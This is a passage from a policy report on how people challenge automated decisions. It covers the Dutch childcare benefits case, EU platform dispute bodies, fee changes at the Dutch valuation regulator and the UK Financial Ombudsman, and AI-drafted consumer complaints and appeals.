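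WIE commissioned these estimates, and drivers who ask for their data may be unusually dissatisfied. By these figures, about half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not lose hourly pay. The court will have to decide whether the algorithm caused the losses and whether drivers who earned as much as before have a claim. Pooling the requests at least makes it possible to test the question, which no single driver could have done. The proposed limits on access requests for purposes other than data protection could make such cases harder to bring.

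### Unions and the Platform Work Directive

Trade unions have had trouble bringing such claims against platforms because many of the workers are legally self-employed. The Dutch union FNV tried to have Uber drivers recognised as employees, but some drivers sided with Uber. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all the drivers as employees, Eurofound (2026) reports. In France, authorities and courts have issued more than 300 decisions on platform workers' status since 2022, according to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, but the bill's sponsors still think a new law is necessary.

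Data protection law avoids this difficulty because it protects people whatever their employment status. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argue in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that Article 22 could give platform workers some of the say over workplace technology that works councils have given European factory workers since the 1920s. A contract can't remove the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. But Article 22 gives these rights to individuals, so a company can answer each objection separately without discussing the system.

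The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review, and so can their representatives where national law or practice allows it. Representatives can also take part in legal proceedings on workers' behalf.

Some of the new rights don't depend on a complaint. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and must involve them in evaluating the systems' effects at least every two years. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives, as long as the cost is reasonable. A union could therefore find out that software suspends drivers on weak evidence before hundreds of them lose their income.

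According to a filing in Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés (2026), the directive extends collective rights to the self-employed. But their representatives get fewer rights than employees' representatives do, and those rights mostly concern personal data. Consultation doesn't give representatives a veto, and workers without representatives can't use these rights.

The directive is too new to have a track record. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. In any country that missed the deadline, drivers will generally have to rely on the GDPR and existing labour law until new legislation takes effect.

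Unions and campaign groups can also divide the work. The European Trade Union Confederation told its members in November 2025 that it was cooperating with WIE on the pay claim (ETUC's *Invitation : Online workshop*, 2025). Unions can reach drivers across Europe, while WIE knows how to obtain and analyse the data. The commercial funder Innsworth Capital provides the money, according to Litigation Finance Insider.

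### Cases nobody takes

All of these cases depended on very few people. One organiser, one Swiss association and one human rights group were behind three fines on Uber. In Australia, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner were among the checks that "did not or could not" stop Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission asked the government to take account of this public-interest work when it funds legal services, and Victoria Legal Aid supported the recommendation. A legal aid office that can barely keep up with its callers may not be able to spare a lawyer for a test case that takes years.

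Organisations choose the cases they can win and pay for. Robodebt had a clear legal error, hundreds of thousands of victims and a defendant with plenty of money. A commercial funder would have little interest in a case where a few hundred people each lost a small amount, or where a system needs correcting but nobody can claim damages. It's also harder to bring one claim for people whose cases differ. A court could decide whether income averaging was lawful without looking at anyone's payslips, but it might have to examine every application to find out whether a recruitment program had rejected good candidates.

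Patterns that nobody outside the organisation can see are the hardest to challenge. Drivers who lose their accounts can find each other online, and benefits claimants may go to the same advice office, but rejected job applicants usually don't know who else applied. A patient or doctor with one unpaid bill could not have spotted the programming mistake that the HHS OIG audit revealed at a Medicare Advantage insurer.

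## What can ombudsmen and independent dispute bodies do?

An ombudsman can investigate a public body at no cost to the person who complains, and can demand files that the person couldn't get. But most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, and they mainly learn of problems when people complain. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the handling of childcare benefits in August 2017, but the government didn't admit how widespread the problem was until 2020. The EU's certified dispute bodies for online platforms, which are newer, can't make binding decisions either. At one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, users won 72% of decisions by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content in dispute.

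### How an ombudsman works

Reinier van Zutphen, who became the Dutch National Ombudsman in 2015, explained the job under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. The transcript is *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Van Zutphen can see any document that isn't a state secret, enter any premises and question people under oath. He hardly ever needs these powers because organisations cooperate voluntarily. He can also open an investigation on his own initiative. An agency must respond to his recommendations and give reasons if it rejects one, but he can't force it to follow them.

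Taking a complaint to an ombudsman removes some of the barriers that make people give up. They don't need a lawyer, and they don't have to work out what the agency's file contains before they can object to it. An ombudsman could also ask for a software system's rules and error logs, which American public defenders often fail to get.

Another barrier is that people must by law complain to the agency first, although Van Zutphen's office helps those who come to it too early. He also can't overrule a decision that a court could review. Someone who thinks a tax bill is too high has to use the normal appeal procedure, but they can complain to him that the tax office ignored their request for more time to pay. His powers are mostly limited to the public sector, and he told the inquiry that he is losing oversight of public services as the government hands them to private companies.

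The office has about 250 staff, and people contact it 25,000 to 30,000 times a year. It refers most of them to the right agency, takes up a few thousand cases itself and investigates about 100 in depth.

The people who complain are also unrepresentative. Van Zutphen said they have traditionally been well educated, good with words and able to spare the time. People in debt may be too ashamed to approach the authority, let alone complain about it. To hear about their problems, his office consults a network of 900 intermediaries, including welfare advisers and debt counsellors. It also looks for people who are missing out, such as pensioners who don't receive a supplement to a small state pension.

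### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that families lost their homes and that the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Van Zutphen testified that the decisions he examined were not automated, although press accounts, such as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), often blame an algorithm. A specialist anti-fraud team had pointed to one childminding agency, and officials then stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. Software may have played a larger part in selecting other parents for scrutiny. The tax authority has admitted that it scrutinised 11,000 people more closely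 because they had dual nationality.

A lawyer brought the case to the Ombudsman in February 2016, complaining that the tax authority was taking far too long over objections she had filed for three clients. She eventually represented about 45 parents from the same agency, so she could see that the problem affected more than one family.

The investigation found that the authority had carried out the legal procedure in the wrong order (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, 2017). The law required it to ask parents for evidence, send a reminder and only then consider suspending or ending a benefit. Instead, in July 2014 it decided to end the benefits of about 232 families from 1 September, and asked for evidence afterwards. It had found gaps in the records of childminders and the agency, but had not established that any particular parent was cheating. The authority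 said it had not asked first because parents might have forged documents.

To keep the benefit, parents had to show that they had paid all their childcare costs for the year. After the decision, many couldn't pay from September without the benefit, so the authority concluded that they had no right to the first eight months' money either and demanded it back. When parents tried to apply again from 1 September, the computer system rejected the application.

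The parents filed 390 objections, even though the letters didn't say which documents were missing. In 41% of these cases the authority missed the legal deadline, by an average of 18 months. By November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and accepted 51% of them.

The Ombudsman recommended that the authority follow the legal procedure in future, tell parents exactly what was missing, apologise and offer compensation, and recheck the objections it had rejected. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, had already ruled in one parent's case in March 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully.

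### What the authority did with the report

The tax authority (Belastingdienst) accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations in its formal reply, *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017). It said that in July 2016 it had already stopped ending benefits in the middle of an investigation. Judged only by whether its recommendations were accepted, the Ombudsman's work would count as an excellent result.

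The parents gained much less. Belastingdienst's *Reactie op uw vragen naar aanleiding van het rapport Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018) reports that the authority rechecked 55 closed files, changed its decision in five, and refused all three claims for damages it had received.

The parents who had never objected fared worst. A third letter, Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), shows that 166 of the 221 parents who lost their benefit had objected. By May 2018, 115 of them (69%) had won back all or part of it, and 24 cases were still open. The authority promised all 166 a written apology, whatever the outcome. It refused to apologise to the other 55, saying they had received the benefit wrongly and had failed to report changes in their circumstances, but it gave no evidence for this in the letter. More than 50 of these parents were also among the 77 who the authority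 concluded had no right to the benefit.

Of those who objected, 69% had the decision overturned, so at least one of the 55 parents who didn't object probably had a good case too. The Ombudsman's written recommendation didn't help these 55, because it covered only rejected objections and pending appeals. Van Zutphen told the inquiry in 2023 that it was unfair to correct the decision only for people assertive enough to reach the highest court. He remembered the authority refusing a wider review, but its letters show that it rechecked some files.

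### Why it took until 2020

In response to the report, an MP asked questions about the case, and the responsible minister promised improvements. But according to *Unprecedented injustice*, the English version of a House of Representatives report, ministers and senior officials treated the case as an isolated problem that they had already solved. The finance committee never took up Van Zutphen's offer to discuss his findings.

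Van Zutphen also accepted some responsibility. He had deliberately limited the investigation to one childminding agency, and said he would now ask whether there were more cases like it. An ombudsman can look for similar cases without waiting for other victims to complain, so the narrow scope wasted one of the office's main advantages. The Australian ombudsman made a comparable mistake in the same year by leaving the legality of Robodebt out of its published report.

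Nextens reports that after another Council of State ruling, Van Zutphen again asked the minister to find a solution for the families. In November 2019, an advisory committee found that the tax authority had been institutionally biased against them. Further reports in March 2020 showed that the problem went well beyond this agency, and the government decided to compensate parents. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the original Dutch version of the parliamentary report, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Administrative judges had upheld the harsh approach until October 2019, so parents who did appeal had little chance of a fair result.

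More than 68,000 people have since come forward as victims, about 300 times the number of families in the Ombudsman's investigation. The delay has also made it harder to identify the real victims. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported claims by unnamed sources that the government had wrongly compensated 20,000 parents. The ministry said officials had assumed their records of letters were incomplete, so had decided to believe parents who said they hadn't received one. If the authority had reviewed every case in 2017, it would have had more recent records and far fewer claims to check.

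An ombudsman's recommendations can work better when others also press the government. Van Zutphen said the Netherlands used to lock up 30,000 people a year over unpaid fines, including many who couldn't afford to pay. The number fell to a few hundred after his office criticised the practice, but he gave much of the credit to police officers in Rotterdam who stopped making the arrests and judges in Amsterdam who rejected requests to jail people.

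### Investigations of automation itself

Other ombudsmen have investigated software. In New South Wales, people complained that the state's revenue office had taken money from their bank accounts to recover unpaid fines, sometimes leaving them with nothing. Software had been issuing the orders to the banks. The state's Ombudsman sought advice from a barrister, who concluded that the fully automated process was unlawful because the law gave the decision to an official. The Ombudsman published this advice in a report to the state parliament in 2021.

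Unlike that investigation, the Ombudsman's next one didn't begin with complaints. The Ombudsman had researchers ask state agencies and local councils which automated systems they used, and in 2024 published a list of well over 200 that were in use or planned. The list helps with the first barrier to a challenge, because people and their advisers can find out that a system exists, but it doesn't show whether the systems make good decisions.

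France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles complaints about public services and discrimination, published a report on algorithms in public services in November 2024. The authority was particularly concerned about partly automated decisions, in which officials may simply approve the software's result. It called for clear criteria for meaningful human involvement and for a right to an explanation even when a decision is only partly automated. That would help people whose cases fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the French government doesn't have to follow the advice.

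### A platform dispute from filing to decision

Ombudsmen for public services can do little about a deleted video or a locked Instagram account. The EU's Digital Services Act created a system of independent bodies, certified by national regulators, to handle such disputes. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine of these bodies in eight countries. All five authors have an interest in the system's success, because two work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

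In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The case went to Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Tech Policy Press (2025) notes that the centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions.

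Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the centre handles disputes. The user creates an account and fills in a short form, free of charge. Staff check that they can handle the dispute. They don't take copyright claims or cases of hacked accounts, for example. They then ask the platform for the content and give it 30 days to respond. Reviewers decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account.

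The photographer had blurred the model's nipples, as Meta's rules required, so the centre recommended that Facebook restore the picture but show it only to adults. Meta did so in March 2026. The centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a case.

Users can choose between the bodies and the platform has to pay for the procedure, so each body has a financial reason to attract users and might get more business by often ruling for them. Certification is supposed to guarantee independence, and there is no evidence in the published figures that this incentive has changed any decisions, but it is a reason to treat the bodies' overturn rates with some caution.

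### Decisions on the merits and by default

If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without reviewing the case. Of the 10,285 decisions it made between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 were default decisions of this kind. The table shows how these varied across three types of dispute, using default figures estimated from the centre's rounded totals.

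| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review of the content | Share of those in the user's favour | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Reported content left online | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

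Users won 88% of decisions if we include the defaults, and 59% if we don't. Only the second figure is evidence about the quality of moderation, but it covers just the disputes that people chose to bring and doesn't separate decisions by software from those by human moderators.

The centre reviewed far more of the content that platforms had left online, partly because it can open the user's link if the platform sends nothing, which it can't do with a suspended account. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In almost all the others, the centre decided in the user's favour without examining any content, and its decision gave Meta no reason to reverse the suspension. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

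User Rights' figures have the same problem. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions were based on missing information.

The European Commission said the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in closed cases. It didn't say how many of those were defaults, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the centre's 59%.

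### The platforms' objections

According to Appeals Centre Europe, YouTube argues that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover comments, and some platforms argue that it doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing prohibited content. In other cases, platforms say they can't find the content. The centre rejects these arguments and says users have already supplied the information that the platforms agreed was enough to locate it.

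Some of these difficulties are real. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they didn't fall under the relevant article. Large platforms may also keep their moderation records in several systems, which makes it hard to assemble an account's full history. But these difficulties can't fully explain why cooperation differs so much between companies.

Platforms' cooperation with dispute bodies can improve. By the time of its first report, Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube had sent it no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and begun to send content.

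### Whether winning changes anything

A platform must engage with the dispute body in good faith, but it can refuse to carry out the decision. User Rights, which tracks the outcomes, found that the content ended up as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, compared with about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include decisions that supported the platform, which are easy to comply with. The share of users who got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

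Many of the users who succeeded did so without a ruling from User Rights, because the platform corrected its own decision after the dispute arrived. This happened in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, including more than half of cases at one platform and about 2% at another.

Platforms follow dispute bodies' decisions especially rarely when organisations want other people's posts removed. Three anti-hate groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than a third of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe decided after reviewing the content. The centre sided with them 68% of the time, but it knows of only a handful of cases where the platform then complied.

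These groups also collect decisions to show regulators where moderation repeatedly fails, for example with hate speech in Slovak that automated filters miss. The Digital Services Act lists complying with dispute bodies' decisions as one way very large platforms can reduce systemic risks, and platforms must publish how many decisions they implement. A regulator can therefore use a pattern of ignored decisions as evidence, even though individual users can't enforce them.

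### How few disputes get this far

In late 2025 the bodies received only about one case for every 3,000 complaints to the platforms, but their use is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had started accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts.

Many users don't know the dispute bodies exist. Platforms have to mention them when they restrict content, but the centre says they still don't do this clearly enough. It wants platforms to include the information in every statement of reasons and in their own appeals process, where users who have just lost an appeal would see it. TikTok told a network of dispute bodies that it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but didn't answer when the network followed up in December.

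Better notices would bring in more cases, but most of the additional Meta users with suspended accounts would currently receive a default decision. Platform users in the EU have to find an independent reviewer themselves, whereas Medicare Advantage patients' cases reach one automatically. The EU users then depend on the company they are challenging to supply the evidence and accept the result.

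## What happens when companies and AI tools file the challenges?

People file far more challenges when companies or AI tools do the work. Some are strong cases that people would never have brought alone, and others are weak cases that the effort of filing used to discourage. The organisations that receive them often respond by making it less profitable to file. Dutch no-win, no-fee firms objected to the tax valuations of 305,000 homes in 2023, but only 36,000 in the first months of 2026, after the government had cut what they could earn. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 85,230 cases from paid representatives in one year and 7,117 in the next, after it began charging them. AI tools cost less than a representative, and one study found that they improved people's results in complaints about American financial companies. But these tools can't supply missing evidence or tell people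 about decisions those people never heard of.

### Why cheap filing brings in weak cases

Suppose an American patient has a one-in-three chance of getting a $60 medical bill cancelled if she appeals. The appeal would save her $20 on average, and few people would spend an afternoon on the phone for that. If a chatbot drafts the letter in ten minutes, the appeal may be worth sending. But an appeal with only a one-in-ten chance, which would save her $6 on average, may then be worth sending too.

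A company that takes its fee only from winnings has a similar effect. The customer fills in a short form and risks nothing, while the company spreads the cost of learning the rules over thousands of cases, so it can take on claims too small for a lawyer. However, it will prefer the cases that pay best, which may not be those that matter most to the people affected.

Effort was never a good filter, because it also stopped ill or busy people with strong cases. But Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) point out in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that many public services depend on it. These services set few limits on the number or length of submissions, and they coped because making one was difficult. Even a modest reduction in effort can have a large effect. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

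### Objections to Dutch property valuations

Dutch municipalities value about 9.5 million properties every year for tax. They generally use statistical models to estimate the values from recent sales and data such as floor area, and valuers do some checking. Owners can object for free. If a professional helps an owner win, the municipality must pay a standard amount towards legal costs, and no-cure-no-pay firms earn their income from these payments.

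The firm can gain much more than the owner. At a tax rate of 0.1%, for example, a €25,000 reduction in a home's value saves the owner €25 a year. Municipalities paid €41 million in legal costs in 2023, or roughly €400 for each successful objection by a firm, assuming firms won as often as other objectors. The figures below come from *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), by the Dutch valuation regulator, the Waarderingskamer.

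| Year | Homes with an objection | Through no-cure-no-pay firms | Other objections | Objections upheld | Legal costs paid, all properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 (8.0%) | 305,000 | 380,000 | 33.7% | €41.0 million |
| 2024 | 355,000 (4.3%) | 188,000 | 167,000 | 33.8% | €32.0 million |
| 2025 | 286,000 (3.3%) | 154,000 | 132,000 | 30.2% | €14.5 million |
| 2026, first months | 220,000 (2.5%) | 36,000 | 184,000 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

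The firms were only partly responsible for the 2023 peak. Home values had risen by 17%, and objections from firms and from other people both more than doubled, according to Waarderingskamer's *Rapport onderzoek afhandeling bezwaren no cure no pay WOZ 2024* (2024). The firms also won more than token reductions. Waarderingskamer's earlier *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ* (2023) found that half of their successful objections lowered a home's value by more than €25,000, compared with €20,000 for other objectors.

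A law that took effect in 2024 cut the payments for legal costs. But in July 2024 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a separate, lower rate for objections of this kind should not apply, as *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* (2025) reports. This may be one reason why the firms kept filing in large numbers for two more years. In early 2026 they hardly advertised, which the regulator attributes to the government's measures.

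Some owners seem to have objected themselves instead of using a firm. People had filed 184,000 objections without a no-cure-no-pay firm in 2026, 38% more than the 133,000 at about the same point in 2025. But home values also rose twice as fast in 2026, by 10.6%, so more owners might have objected anyway.

The regulator thinks owners are still well protected, because municipalities are easy to reach, many correct mistakes informally, and people have not complained in the media about access. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence. When the regulator examined 80 municipalities more closely, it found the initial valuations and the data behind them inadequate in about 15. New rules will require municipalities to check a home's details with its owner periodically before valuing it, which could prevent some errors without owners having to object.

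### The UK ombudsman's charge for representatives

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial companies such as banks and insurers. It is free for consumers but charges the company a case fee, which was £650 in 2024/25. Law firms and claims management companies, which pursue compensation for consumers in return for a share of it, used to pay nothing to bring a case. They could therefore bring a weak case at little cost, even though a bank might have to pay £650. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman*, the Treasury had heard concerns that some of these firms used the fee to pressure companies into settling.

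Since April 2025, representatives have had to pay too. In the first year, they could bring ten cases free and paid £250 for each further case, with £175 refunded if the consumer won. The table's figures come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*. They exclude complaints about motor finance commission and don't separate automated decisions from decisions by staff.

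| | Represented, 2024/25 | Represented, 2025/26 | Direct, 2024/25 | Direct, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 85,230 | 7,117 | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Consumer won | 25% | 37% (first nine months) | 35% | 30% (first nine months) |
| Abandoned, of closed cases | 19% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Withdrawn, of closed cases | 14% | 14% | 10% | 13% |

The ombudsman calls this a success. Representatives abandoned or withdrew almost 27,000 fewer cases, and those cases could have cost financial companies over £17 million in fees. More people complained directly, which lets them keep all their compensation. The ombudsman concludes that the evidence does not suggest that access to justice has fallen.

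That conclusion is too optimistic. If we apply each year's success rate to all the represented cases, about 21,000 consumers won before the charge and 2,600 after it. If the rates exclude abandoned and withdrawn cases, wins fell from about 14,000 to 2,200. Direct complaints rose by almost 22,000, but a smaller share succeeded, so they produced about as many wins as before. Some of the missing claimants may have settled with their bank earlier, and 38% of the represented cases from 2025/26 were still open. Even so, the charge seems to have stopped thousands of good claims as well as weak ones.

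For example, suppose a representative spends £50 preparing a case and earns £300 from a win. Without the charge, the case is worth bringing if it has more than a 17% chance of winning. With the charge, a win leaves a profit of £175 and a loss costs £300, so the chance must be above 63%. If a win earns £1,000, the threshold falls to 26%. The charge therefore discourages small claims most, including some that are more likely than not to succeed. Representatives told the ombudsman that they had often dropped lower-value cases.

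Since April 2026, representatives have paid £80 per case if the consumer wins and £260 if the company does, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The largest representatives pay quarterly in advance, while smaller ones now pay only when a case closes. Losing a case still costs £180 more than winning it.

### Credit disputes in the United States

American credit-repair companies charge people to dispute entries in their credit files. A credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete an entry it can't verify, so a flood of disputes can sometimes get accurate entries removed. Bureaus are allowed to reject disputes they reasonably consider frivolous. This protects them from mass filing, but they may also reject a dispute about a real error if the letter looks like a template.

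People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, which passes the complaint to the company. Most complaints concern credit reports. The number has grown fivefold since 2022, according to Сизов (2026) in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. The public database doesn't link complaints from the same person, so it can't show how many come from repeat filers. The rise began around January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so AI is not the only cause.

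The best evidence on whether AI helps comes from *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, in which Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1.13 million complaints from the same database, covering March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if detection software gave it a score of at least 99%. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing to 9.8% by March 2024. Companies offered some relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of these cases, compared with 39.9% of complaints that people had probably written themselves.

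People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also looked at how many households in complainants' areas had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, but before ChatGPT, neither predicted which complaints succeeded. If they affect success only through AI use, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). That assumption is hard to prove because other things could have changed in these areas too. For example, credit-repair companies could have become more active in some of them after 2022.

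The researchers also ran three experiments with 1,010 participants, who imagined that they handled complaints for a company. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to improve the writing without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, participants were 0.17 to 0.32 points more willing to compensate people whose complaints had been edited. The effect was small and the decisions were imaginary, but the results suggest that better writing alone helps a complaint.

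The people who used AI also seem to be people who would otherwise have done worse. Early use was highest in areas where more people spoke another language at home. Shin and colleagues therefore call AI an "equalizer". But if companies were only responding to polished writing, the advantage may disappear once everyone's complaint is polished. The data end in March 2024, when companies were unlikely to be checking for AI.

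### AI tools for health insurance appeals

*How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes patients using AI to challenge insurers that also use it to refuse care. On GetMyYes, for example, a patient can upload a refusal letter and get a free summary in plain English (*Health insurance appeal help, step by step*). A set of appeal documents costs $5, or $20 with a fuller service. The patient has to check the documents and send them.

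AI appeal tools can draw on more cases than most patients or doctors will ever see. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for an MRI scan until the patient has had an X-ray, and a California regulator has already overturned a similar refusal. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) explains that the software could reuse the regulator's reasoning. One person's successful appeal could then help others, although somebody still has to check that the cases are alike.

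Vendors' success rates don't show how much their tools help. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 81% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, so an 80% success rate among these patients would be no better than average. As with lawyers' clients, people who use a tool may have stronger cases, and satisfied customers are more likely to report their results. Without a randomised trial, we can't tell whether the tools help people win more appeals or only make appeals easier to write.

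Finding out what the insurer knew is often the harder task. *Claim File Helper*, a free tool from the American news organisation ProPublica, writes a letter asking for the insurer's file on the case, which can include internal notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients have had refusals overturned after a recording showed that the insurer's staff had introduced an error, which a chatbot could not have found from the refusal letter alone.

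### The rise in AI-written complaints

Complaints bodies on several continents report the same change. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service reviewed a small sample of cases in which people had responded to its first assessment, and found that AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of the responses (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*). Some of these responses were useful, but others cited laws or past decisions that did not exist. In extreme cases, paid representatives sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Checking this material takes staff time and delays other people's cases, though Harris, the service's chief operating officer, says it is not yet a major operational problem for the sector.

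The UK's information regulator, the ICO, has found similar mistakes in requests for government records. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) warns that some requests misquote the law. Ireland's data protection authority, which handles many complaints about large technology companies, has also seen a surge in complaints and now asks people to send "something short and to the point", according to Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026).

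Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in demand or for more complicated submissions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants challenged refusals of money more often because doing so had become easy, but there was no evidence that they were more likely to succeed.

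It is hard to say how much of the increase AI has caused. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect, and they had figures over time for only 25 of their 84 cases. One of the cases is the Dutch valuation objections, but the number of homes involved has fallen every year since 2023. AI may have made those objections longer, but it has not produced a lasting rise in their number. Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and reports a broad upward trend in *Generative complaints*. However, none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

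The extra complaints are not necessarily weak. Britain's public service ombudsmen considered between 16% and 42% more complaints in 2024–25 than two years earlier, according to *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing by the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The four that reported success rates found failings in 71% to 86% of the cases they decided. These rates mostly cover complaints that had passed an initial check, so they don't show how many weak ones arrived. The briefing attributes the rise partly to AI, but also to problems in public services and greater awareness of ombudsmen.

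### Which obstacles AI can remove

AI mainly helps with the obstacles a person faces after learning of a decision and before having to prove their case.

| Obstacle | What an AI tool can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing about the decision | Explain a letter the person has received | An applicant who gets no notice has nothing to upload |
| Not knowing the right or the procedure | Explain the rules and find the deadline | The tool may invent a rule |
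| Writing the appeal | Draft it in minutes | The person must check it |
| Getting evidence | Ask for a file and list what is missing | A doctor, employer or the organisation itself must supply it |
| No legal right to an independent decision | Suggest another route | The tool can't create a right or make a ruling binding |
| Giving up after a refusal | Write the next appeal and track dates | The person may still be ill, afraid or short of time |

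AI tools could help many more people challenge decisions, even if most still drop out. In the earlier example of eight steps, where four in five people got through each one, 17% reached the end. If AI removed three of those steps, for instance knowing about the right, finding the procedure and preparing the appeal, 33% would reach the end, almost twice as many.

AI agents may do more to help people persist, because they can watch for deadlines and send reminders. But in the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, people almost always used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. An agent also can't force a doctor to write a letter or Meta to give a dispute body the content of a suspended account.

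People who struggle with formal writing may gain the most from AI tools. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Basic chatbots are free, but the most capable agents cost money. People also need internet access and enough confidence to spot a false statement. If authorities respond to the surge in challenges by charging fees or requiring in-person appointments, they may shut out poorer people whom the tools had helped.

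### When both sides use AI

Organisations have also begun to respond with AI. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, public bodies introduced AI tools because of the surge, usually for a single task such as spotting fake medical certificates. In 14 cases they made submissions harder to file. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses AI to help its staff get through cases but says people will continue to make its decisions.

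An AI summary could make reviews fairer if it includes the facts and leaves out the style, because a clumsy letter would then have the same chance as a polished one. But the summary might also omit the detail that makes a case unusual, and a reviewer who reads only the summary wouldn't know that anything was missing. In that case, the human review the person asked for would in effect be a second automated decision, signed by a human.

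Organisations may also start to distrust anything that looks AI-written. Shin and colleagues warn that this would hurt the disadvantaged people who seem to benefit most from the tools. The same letter can cite an invented law and report a genuine billing error, so it would also be unfair to judge a complaint by who drafted it.

Insurers might also change their behaviour if AI multiplied the number of appeals. An insurer that now grants nearly all appeals could refuse less care in the first place, which would help even patients who never appeal. Or it could use AI to contest the appeals it used to grant, which would leave patients with more appeals to write and a lower chance of winning each one.

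## What would accountability that works look like?

Accountability that works would probably combine individual rights with checks that don't depend on complaints. An appeal helps the person who makes it and brings in facts the organisation didn't have. Checks can also find faults that affect thousands of people who never appeal. Scholars disagree about how far accountability can rely on individual rights, which matters to any government with a limited budget.

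### The argument for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that Americans should have an individual right to challenge decisions made by AI. They model it on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away their liberty or property.

The argument for a right to contest is partly about dignity, because a hearing lets people speak for themselves. That can matter to them even if they lose, as it did to the woman near Boston whose housing authority took away her voucher. The right also helps to correct errors, because people often know facts the software doesn't have, such as that a debt on their file belongs to someone else. And an organisation's power over people is more legitimate if it has to answer their objections.

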